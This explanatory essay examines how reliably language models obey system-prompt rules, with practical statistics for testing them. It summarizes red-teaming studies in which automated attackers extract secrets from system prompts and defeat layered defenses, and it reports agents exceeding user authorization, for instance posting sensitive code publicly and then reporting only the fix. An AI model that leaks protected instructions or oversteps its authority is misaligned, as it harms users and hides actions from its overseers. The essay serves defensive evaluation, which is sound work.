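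The gains came with small losses elsewhere. The trained model's answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71% before training, and its score on a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its results in science and mathematics hardly changed. It also did not become generally unhelpful. On harmless requests that only looked forbidden, its accuracy rose from 79% to 100%, although Guo and colleagues had trained it on very similar requests. Training might also have helped when system and developer instructions conflicted, but compliance stayed at 86%.

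Repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. Similar additions to the trained model's prompt improved robustness only a little and reduced ability more, and some made the model less robust. Practitioners who reuse old defensive wording with a newer model should test whether it still helps.

Guo and colleagues then reversed the training: they kept the trained model fixed and rewarded an attacking model for every rule it made the trained model break. Attacks rarely succeeded at first, but their success rate rose as the attacker learned, though more slowly when the monitor was in place. A rule that holds during a test can therefore become weaker as attackers improve, even if the model and prompt stay the same.

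### One secret in 363 models

NEVAN, a November 2026 study by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, tested for such failures in a wider range of models than these experiments did. It covered all 363 models that accept and produce text in the catalog of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many providers. Each model received the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character string and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to get each model to output the string.

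It succeeded with 296 models, or 82% of the catalog. Another 50 had answered without disclosing the string when the campaign ended, and the researchers list these as pending. They discarded the remaining 17 because they could not test them. Some, for instance, were no longer available or produced only audio. Of the models they could test, 86% disclosed the string.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues treat a disclosure as evidence only that the model put a user's request above an explicit system instruction at least once. The model might not do so regularly, or reveal something that looks valuable, such as a credit card number, which might trigger other training. The result also can't be generalized to other models, even from the same vendor, or to willingness to produce harmful content. If a model did not disclose the string, this shows only that the attempts so far had failed.

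The 82% is therefore a share of models, not a failure rate. A model counts the same whether it revealed the string after the first message or the five-hundredth. The catalog also gives a niche role-play model the same weight as one used by millions of people, and it includes many versions of the same model, so the 363 results are not independent.

Most of the campaign's disclosures came early. A first round of standard approaches produced disclosures from 234 of the 296 models, 213 of them after a single message. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and added 59 more. When the researcher then steered it through the remaining models, about 2,700 conversations produced one disclosure.

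Most models failed almost at once, while the rest held up against thousands of attempts. If all models had the same small chance of failing in each conversation, successful attempts would have kept coming at a steady rate. The wording of the rule was identical throughout, so the choice of model may matter more to a practitioner than the wording.

The 50 pending models include the newest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in the catalog, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. But they also include GPT-5-Mini, and paid testers got that model to break its rules in over a third of their assignments. Those testers may have targeted a different type of rule, and their methods differed, but the overlap is a good reason to accept the researchers' caution that a model on this list is not proven to be robust. Some fairly recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, disclosed the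 string.

### Nine defenses over hundreds of rounds

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) kept the model constant and varied the defenses, whereas NEVAN kept the prompt constant and varied the model. The researchers, from the University of Michigan and the company Swept AI, put three secrets into the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and tested nine setups, one of which had no protection. A second copy of Gemini attacked each setup with ten messages per round, kept the most successful ones, and varied them in the next round. The study covers more than 20,000 attacks.

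After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks per version, most of the defenses looked good, and only the unprotected version had disclosed all three secrets. When testing continued for up to 500 rounds, every individual defense that relied on the model failed. A prompt with rules such as never revealing credentials lasted 49 rounds. One that declared that the system prompt had top priority lasted 247, and one that stated the security rules at the beginning and the end lasted 277.

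These failures came suddenly, with the attacker getting nothing, or at most a harmless phrase from the instructions, for a long time before a single round produced all or nearly all of the protected material. The prompt with rules at both ends leaked only one trivial fragment in its first 250 attacks and failed after about 2,770. A practitioner who watches for a gradual rise in small leaks could easily miss this, and the two hours of testing that one of Lee and Kahng's interviewees described would have ended long before the failure. But each defense seems to have had only one long run, so the order in which they failed may be partly luck.

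Deep and colleagues tested an output filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. They ran the test three times with the filter alone and three times with all the defenses combined, and they report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the total for each setup.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the filter and the scoring both looked for exact pieces of text. The filter blocked any reply that repeated a secret verbatim, but if a reply had contained the secret in an altered form, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have recorded no leak. The experiment could therefore hardly have detected a failure of the filter. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both methods miss altered secrets.

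The protected item was a password, which also suited the filter because software can search for a known string. A refund promise can be worded in many ways, so the study supports a filter as an easy extra barrier around secrets but offers little help with the shop's refund rule.

Defenses outside the model can also fail. One version screened incoming messages with a list of suspicious patterns and a separate classifier, and it failed after 39 rounds, sooner than any of the prompts. An input filter has to catch a practically unlimited number of phrasings, while an output filter has to look for only three strings.

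Another result runs counter to the study's main finding. When the researchers combined several prompt-based guardrails with input screening, leaving out only the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked fragments of the instructions, but none leaked a secret. Each of those guardrails had failed within 300 rounds on its own. Deep and colleagues treat the result as damage limitation. It may be no more than that, since a longer run might have ended in another sudden failure, but it is also evidence that imperfect defenses can protect better together than alone.

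Swept AI sells tests of AI systems, and the paper recommends that companies keep sensitive applications away from the public until they have validated the safeguards with tools like Swept AI's. The measurements do not depend on that advice, but the company's interest may explain why the abstract presents the filter's record without mentioning the shared string matching, which appears only near the end.

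The researchers also attacked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and obtained all three secrets from both. The attack reached its worst result after ten rounds on GPT-5.4 and after 300 on Claude. In this part of the study, the system prompt had no added rule to protect the secrets, so the leaks show how these models treat sensitive text by default rather than how well they follow a rule. Each model acted as its own attacker, so a slow result could mean a strong defender or a weak attacker.

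### Do newer models make the worry obsolete?

Many of the worst figures come from models that practitioners would not choose for a new project today, and models have improved quickly since. In tests from early 2025, Mu and colleagues found that o3-mini, an early reasoning model, was much better than its predecessors at finding a relevant rule in a long context, but had improved less at resolving conflicts between a rule and a user. Developers have since trained models to resolve such conflicts. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2026) trained models to consider how a request relates to higher-ranking instructions before answering, which improved their results in conflicts by about 20 percentage points.

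OpenAI's own tests show the largest gains. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI reports 99.99% robustness for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in a test where a user tries to override system or developer instructions, and calls that test saturated.

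For a rough estimate of what this would mean for the shop, suppose that 100 of its 10,000 weekly conversations are with people as persistent as the paid testers, who made 33 attempts each. At GPT-5-Mini's rate of 36.2%, about 36 of them would succeed every week. With a failure rate of 0.01% per attempt, the formula gives each person a 0.3% chance of success, so the shop would see about one success every three weeks. An improvement of that size would give a reasonable team less to worry about, and practitioners are right to trust a current model more than one from 2025.

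There are reasons not to take the 99.99% at face value, though. It appears to be a rate per query, since the system card uses that unit for its neighboring test. It also comes from an automated attacker, and OpenAI uses the same general approach to train its models, so it is uncertain how well the figure predicts the success of people who try something else. The model that Guo and colleagues trained scored 100% on a fixed internal test of prompt injection, yet human testers still broke its rules in 11.7% of their assignments.

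For jailbreaks, OpenAI uses a stricter measure that comes closer to the failure rate per determined user. An adaptive attacker gets $n$ attempts over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help on any attempt. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. Scoring conflicts with the system prompt the same way would be more useful to practitioners than a more precise failure rate per query.

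Attacks through outside content still succeed more often. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks hidden in material that an agent might read while coding, using tools or operating a computer. An attacker making 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A shop's AI assistant is less exposed to these attacks if it only chats with customers than if it also reads their emails and attachments.

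Agents also face conflicts that a hierarchy of four roles doesn't cover. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that the usual hierarchy has fewer than five levels, while a real agent may receive instructions from many more sources that deserve different degrees of trust. A model that perfectly ranks user messages below system messages can still have no rule for choosing between two tools that disagree, or between contradictory messages from a manager and a colleague.

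A newer model version can also refuse less reliably than the one before it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that, with the separate classifiers switched off, rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests that GPT-6 Astra had refused under the same conditions. OpenAI corrected this before release, and the versions with full safeguards refused throughout. These refusals come from safety training, not a system prompt, but the case shows that an update can undo a protection that a team tested in the previous version.

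Finally, many applications do not run on the newest models. A team may pick a small model because it is fast and cheap, or keep an old one because its prompt already works there. Most models in NEVAN's catalog disclosed their string, and all of them were available to developers in October 2026. Even without an attacker, a small model can break rules often. Mu and colleagues tested models on plain requests that use no tricks, though many conflict with a realistic system prompt. GPT-5-Mini passed 82% of these tests before the hierarchy training and 89% after it. About half of the tests add a list of forbidden words, which makes them harder than most real conversations, and a judge model may have misgraded some answers. Still, a team whose assistant runs on a model of this kind can't rely on GPT-6 Astra's results.

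## Why everyday professional use hides these failures

Paid testers competing for a bounty and simulated conversations of fifty turns are both a long way from an ordinary day at the shop. If most customers ask one or two polite questions and leave, the people who run the shop could watch their assistant for months without seeing it break a rule. That would explain how someone can have a lot of experience with an assistant and still trust its system prompt too much. The argument has four premises:

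1. Most professional conversations are short, cooperative and within the assistant's intended scope.
2. Failures mostly happen in other conditions, such as long or hostile conversations.
3. Failures in ordinary use leave little trace.
4. People judge reliability from their own experience, and small samples often miss rare events.

The second premise implies that ordinary users rarely encounter a failure. If it is false, they encounter failures fairly often, and the argument works only if they don't notice them. The weaker the second premise is, the more the argument relies on the third.

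### Short conversations about work

Most chats are much shorter than the 50 turns in *SEQUOR*. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that the median conversation with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok in ShareChat, a collection of shared chats, had three exchanges, each a user message and a reply. The median was one exchange for the search assistant Perplexity and two in WildChat, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations.

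Support chats at Nubank, a bank with a large business in Brazil, are closer to the shop's. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers the bank's customers' questions about card delivery. In real conversations, 36.8% of customers sent at most two messages, 24.0% sent at least six and 10.6% sent at least eight. In 89% of conversations, the customer wrote no more than 50 words in total. A rule that weakens only after ten turns would usually hold in conversations like these.

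Conversations about tasks with a single output are especially short. In the WildChat data, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found an average of 1.35 turns for translation and 1.39 for data analysis, compared with 3.13 for tutoring and for health and self-care, and 2.96 for relationships and personal reflection. Conversations on the personal topics are longer, and they resemble the ones that moved Lu and colleagues' models out of character.

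Work use involves little of either. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 82 to 89% of the use of Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat is for work. Of the roughly 175,000 prompts it classified from one week in February 2026, only a little over 2% were for informal exchange or entertainment. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that people with ChatGPT Enterprise accounts mostly use ChatGPT for writing, communication and pulling information together. Both teams studied their own company's product, but they had access to data that outsiders lack. Neither team measured whether users were cooperative or stayed within scope. For example, asking Copilot what a colleague earns and asking it for the holiday calendar are both information inquiries.

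The medians also don't show how many of the models' replies come from long conversations. The ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat had a median of 3 exchanges but a mean of 7.5. The shorter half can account for at most $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ of those 7.5, so at least 80% of the replies came from the longer half. People may prefer to share unusually long chats, but the same calculation for WildChat, with a median of 2 and a mean of 3.3, still gives at least about 70%. A practitioner who pictures a typical conversation therefore leaves out the longer ones, where most replies appear.

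Agents weaken the first premise further, because they already produce most of the output when people work with AI, even though most people still use chat. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports that in June 2026 only 17.3% of OpenAI's organizational users had used its agent, Codex, in the previous 28 days, but Codex produced 63.3% of the text those users generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. The share of individual Codex users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced human more than eight hours also grew nearly tenfold in the first half of the year.

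Agents also work with far more text than a chat assistant does. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that a few very long sessions dominate. At the median step, Claude had about 126,000 tokens in its context and Codex about 116,000. Gamage found that Mistral broke the bullet-point rule half the time at roughly 15,000 tokens. Current coding models are probably much better than Mistral at keeping rules in long contexts, but they routinely work at lengths that most tests of drift never reached. Compaction, which Yue blamed for her agent's behavior, was rare in the *TraceLab* sessions.

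The evidence supports the first premise well for the shop's assistant, as long as it only chats, but the premise is a poor fit for a company whose developers leave agents running for hours.

### Failures in ordinary work

Lee and Kahng's moderator made far more mistakes on posts written to make it fail than on typical ones, as the second premise predicts. AuthorizationBench, a benchmark from October 2026, gives reason to doubt that this pattern holds for agents.

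*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorized, and builds 286 tasks from them in a simulated environment. Each task consists of an instruction, the results that count as completing it, and the actions the instruction does not cover. In one, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and lets it consult a forum. The agent can also post there from the user's account, but the user has not authorized this. In the run the paper describes, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix.

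They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total. A judge model classified each run by whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had overstepped. A person reviewed a sample of 100 runs and agreed with 97% of the model's classifications of overstepping.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's framework. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Tasks had a five-minute limit, so drift over a long session can't explain much of the overstepping.

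Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary pressure with attacks using 87 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the environment contained a malicious injection that either ordered the agent to overstep or misled it about what the user had authorized. In the other, the agent faced a benign pressure typical of normal work, which could come from the user's instructions, a file or a message from someone else. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under benign pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection. All four models overstepped more often under benign pressure, by margins ranging from about 4 percentage points for GLM 5.3 to about 8 for Claude Sonnet 5.

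A likely reason is that developers train models to recognize injections. A line that tells an agent to ignore its user looks suspicious, while a half-finished job in a shared folder looks like something a helpful assistant would finish. But the attacker couldn't revise these injections, and Nasr and colleagues showed that attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can. So the result doesn't show that ordinary work is more dangerous than a determined attacker.

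The 19.2% probably overstates the risk in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That follows only if the user's tasks are like the benchmark's, which all derive from cases in which an agent had already overstepped. The sandbox also lacked the access controls that many real systems use to block forbidden actions.

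The boundaries also differ from the shop's rules. They come from the user's request, often without being spelled out, and an agent may cross one because it misjudged what the user meant. A rule like "Never promise a refund" leaves less room for misjudgment. But many system prompts define an agent's scope about as loosely, for example by telling it to "help the finance team with invoices".

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 695 incidents from two public databases. They found that in many of them the agent had misread an ordinary request, with no adversary or unsafe instruction involved. These incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate because the collection doesn't include uses where nothing went wrong.

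The second premise holds only in a weaker form. Long and hostile conversations probably have higher failure rates, at least where the rule is explicit and the model is good. But failures also happen in ordinary work, and agents that face an awkward situation during a normal task may overstep quite often. If their users still notice few failures, many of those failures must be hard to notice.

### Failures that nobody reports

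AuthorizationBench suggests that the most natural check on an agent, whether it did the job, is useless for finding oversteps. Agents completed the task in 6,327 of the 6,864 runs and overstepped their authority in 1,209 of those completed runs, or 19.1%, almost the same as the 19.2% rate for all runs. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks and also had the highest rates of finishing the job while overstepping.

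More than a third of the oversteps (36.6%) came from tasks in which the forbidden action did not directly harm safety or privacy. For example, an agent asked only to suggest emails for deletion might delete a few old promotions itself. The user loses nothing and may never find out, but the same behavior in another inbox could delete an important message.

Companies that evaluate their assistants often use measures that don't detect guardrail failures. Alcobaça and colleagues judged Nubank's assistants in live tests by customer satisfaction and by the share of sessions in which the customer did not ask for a human. Those are sensible goals for a support team, but if the shop used the same two measures, a forbidden refund promise would probably improve both, since the customer would leave happy and have no reason to ask for a human. Nubank's team also had judge models score real conversations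 against specific criteria, and this revealed failures that a team looking only at satisfaction scores would miss.

Customers have more reason to report a wrongful refusal, such as declining to say when a parcel will arrive, than a wrongful answer that gives them what they wanted. Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly refuses 40 customers in a month and wrongly promises money to another 40. If a quarter of the first group complain and only one person in the second says anything, the shop hears about ten refusals and one promise. A reasonable person reading those complaints would conclude that the prompt is too strict and loosen it.

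There is some evidence that users welcome answers that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations (not Zeng's paper with a similar title), examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions that could moderately or severely distort their beliefs, judgments or actions. Where distortion had actually occurred, ratings were well below average if it affected users' value judgments or actions, but still above average if it affected their picture of reality. So users do object to some bad answers, but they are least likely to object to those that have left them with false beliefs. The parallel with the shop is loose, because these interactions did not necessarily break any written rule and most users never rate anything.

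Breaches of some rules also leave more of a trace than others. If the assistant promises a customer a refund, the customer will probably come back for the money and the shop will learn of the promise, although the employee who handles the claim may pay it without telling the developers. If the assistant reveals a customer's address to a stranger, that customer has no way of knowing. The premise is therefore stronger for the shop's second rule than for its first.

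#### What users do notice

Users do notice some instruction failures, and have complained publicly about several hundred of them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts about AI tools from eight Reddit communities and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user had not expected. Of the 6,623 separate failures in those posts, 15.4% were agents that kept running without making progress. Violations of an explicit instruction came second at 13.0%, and another 7.5% were actions outside the scope of the task.

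The posts can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because people post about unusual or infuriating experiences. So Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who used agents regularly. They first asked each person to describe a failure from memory. Only 36 described a specific one, and together the answers covered 14 of the study's 23 kinds of failure. Each person then read short scenarios for five kinds and said whether anything similar had happened to them. All 23 kinds had happened to somebody. Of the 16 people who were asked about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it from memory. Across the 23 kinds, how often people recalled a failure had no correlation with how often they recognized it.

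The same participants expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice. Only five of 17 had known an agent to bypass a security control, and one of 14 had known one to expose private information. Both kinds may be rare, or users may miss them, and a survey of users cannot show which. At most 17 people rated each kind, and many were imagining the failure. Still, the result gives practitioners a reason not to treat the failures users report as a fair sample of all failures.

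In the Reddit data, the group of failures that includes ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31% of the total to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, which agrees with the benchmarks. But this share could also have fallen just because other complaints grew.

People who have seen a written rule fail often respond by writing another one. Changing the prompt or system instructions was the most common answer, at 36%, when participants said how they would work differently after a failure.

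Wang and colleagues found that in 152 of their 695 incidents (about 22%), nobody noticed the error before it affected later steps or other people. In one case, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a reversed access check that blocked the people it should have let in. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. The 22% figure doesn't measure how many failures go unnoticed in general, because an incident gets into a public database only after somebody has noticed it.

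### Learning from uneventful experience

A team that has noticed no failures has to decide what to infer from that, a kind of judgment psychologists have studied with gambles. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues (2004) offered people choices such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10% chance of losing 32. One group read the odds, while the other learned about them by pressing buttons to sample outcomes from each option as many times as they liked before making one real choice. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

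Many in the second group had probably never seen the large loss. They typically drew about 15 times in total, and someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10% chance of a bad outcome has a 48% chance of never getting one ($0.9^7 \approx 0.48$). Recent draws also influenced them more than earlier ones. Their choices were sensible given the misleading sample they had seen.

The problem with fifteen draws can also affect a business with thousands of conversations, because sample size matters only in relation to how rare the failure is. A person who draws ten times at a 10% failure rate can expect one failure on average, and so can a shop that has 2,000 conversations at a 0.05% failure rate, but both have a good chance of seeing none.

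The sociologist Diane Vaughan described another way people develop the same confidence in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers on the Space Shuttle program repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after flights. The damage was not supposed to happen, but each shuttle had come back safely, and with every safe return the engineers saw it more as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed and the crew of Challenger died. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Unlike Hertwig's participants, who had often not seen the warning sign, the engineers had seen it many times and had come to accept it.

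At the shop, this might begin when the owner reads a log in which the assistant tells a customer, "I'm sure we'll get your money back to you". She winces, but the customer never claims the money. After five such cases she may stop thinking of the phrase as a breach, even though the sixth customer is no less likely to make a claim.

The study of 73 agent users offers weak evidence of something similar. People who had experienced a given kind of failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues compare this to the gap that Hertwig and colleagues found. The sample could equally explain the result, since the survey recruited frequent users, and people whose agents had done serious damage might no longer use them often. Experiencing a failure can also teach people that it really is minor.

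Wang and colleagues describe a case of reliance that grew through uneventful use, though of a car rather than a language model. A Tesla driver had used Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

#### Approving without looking

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on how trust in a language model changes with experience. It reports how often users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each step. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the rise may come from people getting around to changing that setting. People who distrusted the agent are also less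 likely to have reached 750 sessions.

Users who do review each step may not be looking closely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Nearly all of those requests may be harmless, so the figure proves little by itself. But Anthropic also had a research vendor test 1,053 paid participants by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, apparently because participants stopped reading after seeing dozens of harmless ones in a row.

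The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that human review works badly, because it published the results to justify replacing these requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That interest does not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5% within a session, though testers being tired and wanting to finish may partly explain it.

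### Has the trust been earned?

It is reasonable to trust an agent more after watching it work through hundreds of sessions, because by then the user knows much more about it than a beginner does. Approving every step is also a burden, and if people catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, dropping the approvals removes little protection.

Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupt Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they apparently save their attention for larger decisions. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected real coding sessions from January to September 2026, found that users interrupted agents or pushed back at fairly stable rates.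 If users as a whole had been growing complacent, those rates might have fallen.

This is decent evidence that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention, but weaker evidence that they would catch a broken rule. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They notice those problems while trying to get the work done. If an agent quietly reads a file outside its scope and still reaches a correct answer, the user has no such reason to step in.

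Whether the trust is earned therefore depends on the experience behind it. Hundreds of good sessions justify trust in the next session of the same kind if the user would have noticed a bad one, and we can work out how much trust they justify.

### The rule of three

Suppose a team has seen no failures in $n$ independent conversations. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

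$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, no failures in $n$ trials gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, $n$ trials would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

One of Lee and Kahng's interviewees described 100 test queries. If all of them had gone well, that would rule out failure rates above about 3%. A user with 750 clean sessions can rule out rates above 0.4% per session, and a shop with 2,000 clean conversations can rule out rates above 0.15%. The shop would need 30,000 clean conversations to rule out rates above 0.01%. Near-identical conversations are not independent tests of the rule, so they count for less than the formula assumes.

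The formula also assumes that the team would have noticed every failure. If it notices only a share $d$ of them, the chance of a record that looks clean is $(1-dp)^n$, and the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{dn}$$

A shop that would notice one breach in five can therefore rule out only rates above 0.75% after 2,000 conversations with no known breach.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of conversation in the sample. The following rates are invented, but they show how much this can matter. Suppose that the shop has 100,000 conversations, which is about ten weeks of traffic:

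| Kind of conversation | Share of traffic | Conversations | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and cooperative | 97% | 97,000 | 0.05% | 49 |
| Long | 2.5% | 2,500 | 5% | 125 |
| Hostile | 0.5% | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| All | 100% | 100,000 | 0.32% | 324 |

About 324 conversations end in a breach, and only 49 of those are short. The other 3% of traffic produces 85% of the failures.

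Before the launch, the shop ran a pilot in which employees and friendly customers had 2,000 short conversations with the assistant. The true failure rate in short conversations is 0.05%, so the chance of seeing no failures in the pilot was $0.9995^{2000} \approx 37\%$. After a clean pilot, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate, which is correct for short conversations. But the shop applied that bound to all its traffic, where the rate is 0.32%, more than twice the bound. That traffic includes customers who argue for thirty messages and customers who try to trick the assistant, and the pilot included neither.

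A random sample of 2,000 conversations from real traffic would have revealed far more. It would contain six or seven failures on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.2% if somebody read all 2,000 carefully. If the shop instead waits for complaints and learns of one breach in five, it has a 27% chance of hearing about none of them.

The table assumes the second premise by giving short conversations a very low failure rate. AuthorizationBench is a reason to try a higher one. At 0.5%, short conversations would produce 485 failures, more than the long and hostile ones combined, and a pilot of 2,000 would almost certainly contain several. The shop could then miss the problem only by overlooking those failures. If it noticed only one in 20, perhaps because the replies sounded helpful and the customers were pleased, it would still have a 61% chance of finishing the pilot without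 noticing any.

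## How a team can calibrate its confidence

The shop's pilot recorded no failures, but the resulting upper bound on the failure rate held only for short, friendly conversations. The shop could have caught the mistake by writing down before launch exactly what it believed about the refund rule, then testing that belief in the kinds of conversation the pilot left out. Confidence is calibrated when stated probabilities match the frequencies later observed. Testing one rule can show that a particular claim was wrong, though not whether a person is well calibrated in general.

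### A claim that a test can refute

"The bot won't promise refunds" is not yet such a claim. Taken literally, a single promise in a million conversations refutes it. Taken loosely, as "hardly ever", nothing does. A testable version names the rule, the kind of user, the conversation length, the model version and a failure rate:

> The assistant promises a refund in no more than 1% of conversations where a customer asks for money back without trying to trick it. This applies to conversations of at most ten messages, with the March version of the model and version 14 of our system prompt.

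The shop needs separate claims for other conditions. It might claim a failure rate of at most 3% in thirty-message conversations, and at most 20% when testers have thirty messages to try to get a promise.

Before it sees any results, the team also has to agree on what counts as a promise. Otherwise someone will decide whether "I'm sure we can sort this out for you" is a breach based on the result they were hoping for. The team can settle most of these arguments in advance by writing a page of borderline replies and marking each one as a breach or not.

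The claim covers only conversations in which a customer asks for a refund. If one customer in ten does so, 300 ordinary conversations contain about 30 that test the rule. Seeing no failures in those 30 rules out only failure rates above about 10%.

### Forecasts before the test

Before anyone runs a test, each team member should independently write down the failure rate they expect for each claim. These forecasts provide the estimates that the surveys of practitioners lack. People tend to remember having expected a result once they have seen it, so the team should date the forecasts and store them where nobody can edit them.

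Forecasting a range is also useful. Suppose a developer forecasts a range for each of four rules under each of five conditions, and is 80% sure that each range contains the true rate. About 16 of the 20 ranges should contain the measured rate, or slightly fewer because of measurement error. If only nine do, her ranges are too narrow, and her next forecast deserves less trust than she gives it.

### Designing the test conversations

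A team needs to test short, long, role-heavy and hostile conversations separately and report a result for each, because a pooled rate would depend mostly on how many of each kind the team ran.

Once the assistant is live, the team can take short conversations from its logs. For long ones, it can write ordinary complaints that reach the refund request only after 20 or 30 messages, and include some pasted emails, since text length matters as well as turn count. Gamage's safe turn depth is far too lenient to use as the limit. Tests involving roles should include a customer who claims to be the manager, one who wants the assistant to play a character, and the character that the shop's own prompt assigns.

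Teams need to score prohibitions and requirements separately. If the assistant gives the order number in every reply but breaks the refund rule in 6% of conversations, its average compliance is 97%, which hides the refund failures, the only ones that cost money.

The result of a hostile test means little unless the team also reports how many testers took part, how many messages each could send, whether they could start over, and what they earned for succeeding. Another team can compare its own result with "five of 20 testers got a promise within 30 messages" but not with "we red-teamed it."

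The same script can also give different results on different runs. In a test of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run agreed with the majority of 20 runs for only 92.5% of prompts, and recommends at least three runs per prompt. But three runs of one script carry less information than single runs of three scripts. If $n$ is the total number of runs, $k$ the number per script and $\rho$ the correlation between runs of the same script, the effective sample size is

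$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If a team runs each of 100 scripts three times, and results from the same script have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. Once the team knows roughly how much the results vary, new scripts are therefore a better use of money than repeats.

### How many conversations to run

By the rule of three, about 300 runs without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1%. The exact figure is 299, the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^n$ is below 5%. If the assistant fails once, the team needs about 475 runs to support the same claim, and if it fails twice, about 630.

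A good rule can easily miss this standard. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half of what the claim allows, all 300 runs will be clean only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, they will all be clean only 74% of the time. One failure in 300 runs therefore doesn't disprove the team's claim, but the team needs more runs to decide.

When there are failures, the team should report an interval. Let $x$ be the number of failures in $n$ runs, so that the observed failure rate is $\hat p = x/n$. With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

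$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

Suppose the assistant promises a refund in 12 of 200 long conversations. The observed rate is 6%, and the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. The shop had claimed no more than 3%, and the whole interval lies above that, so the claim was wrong.

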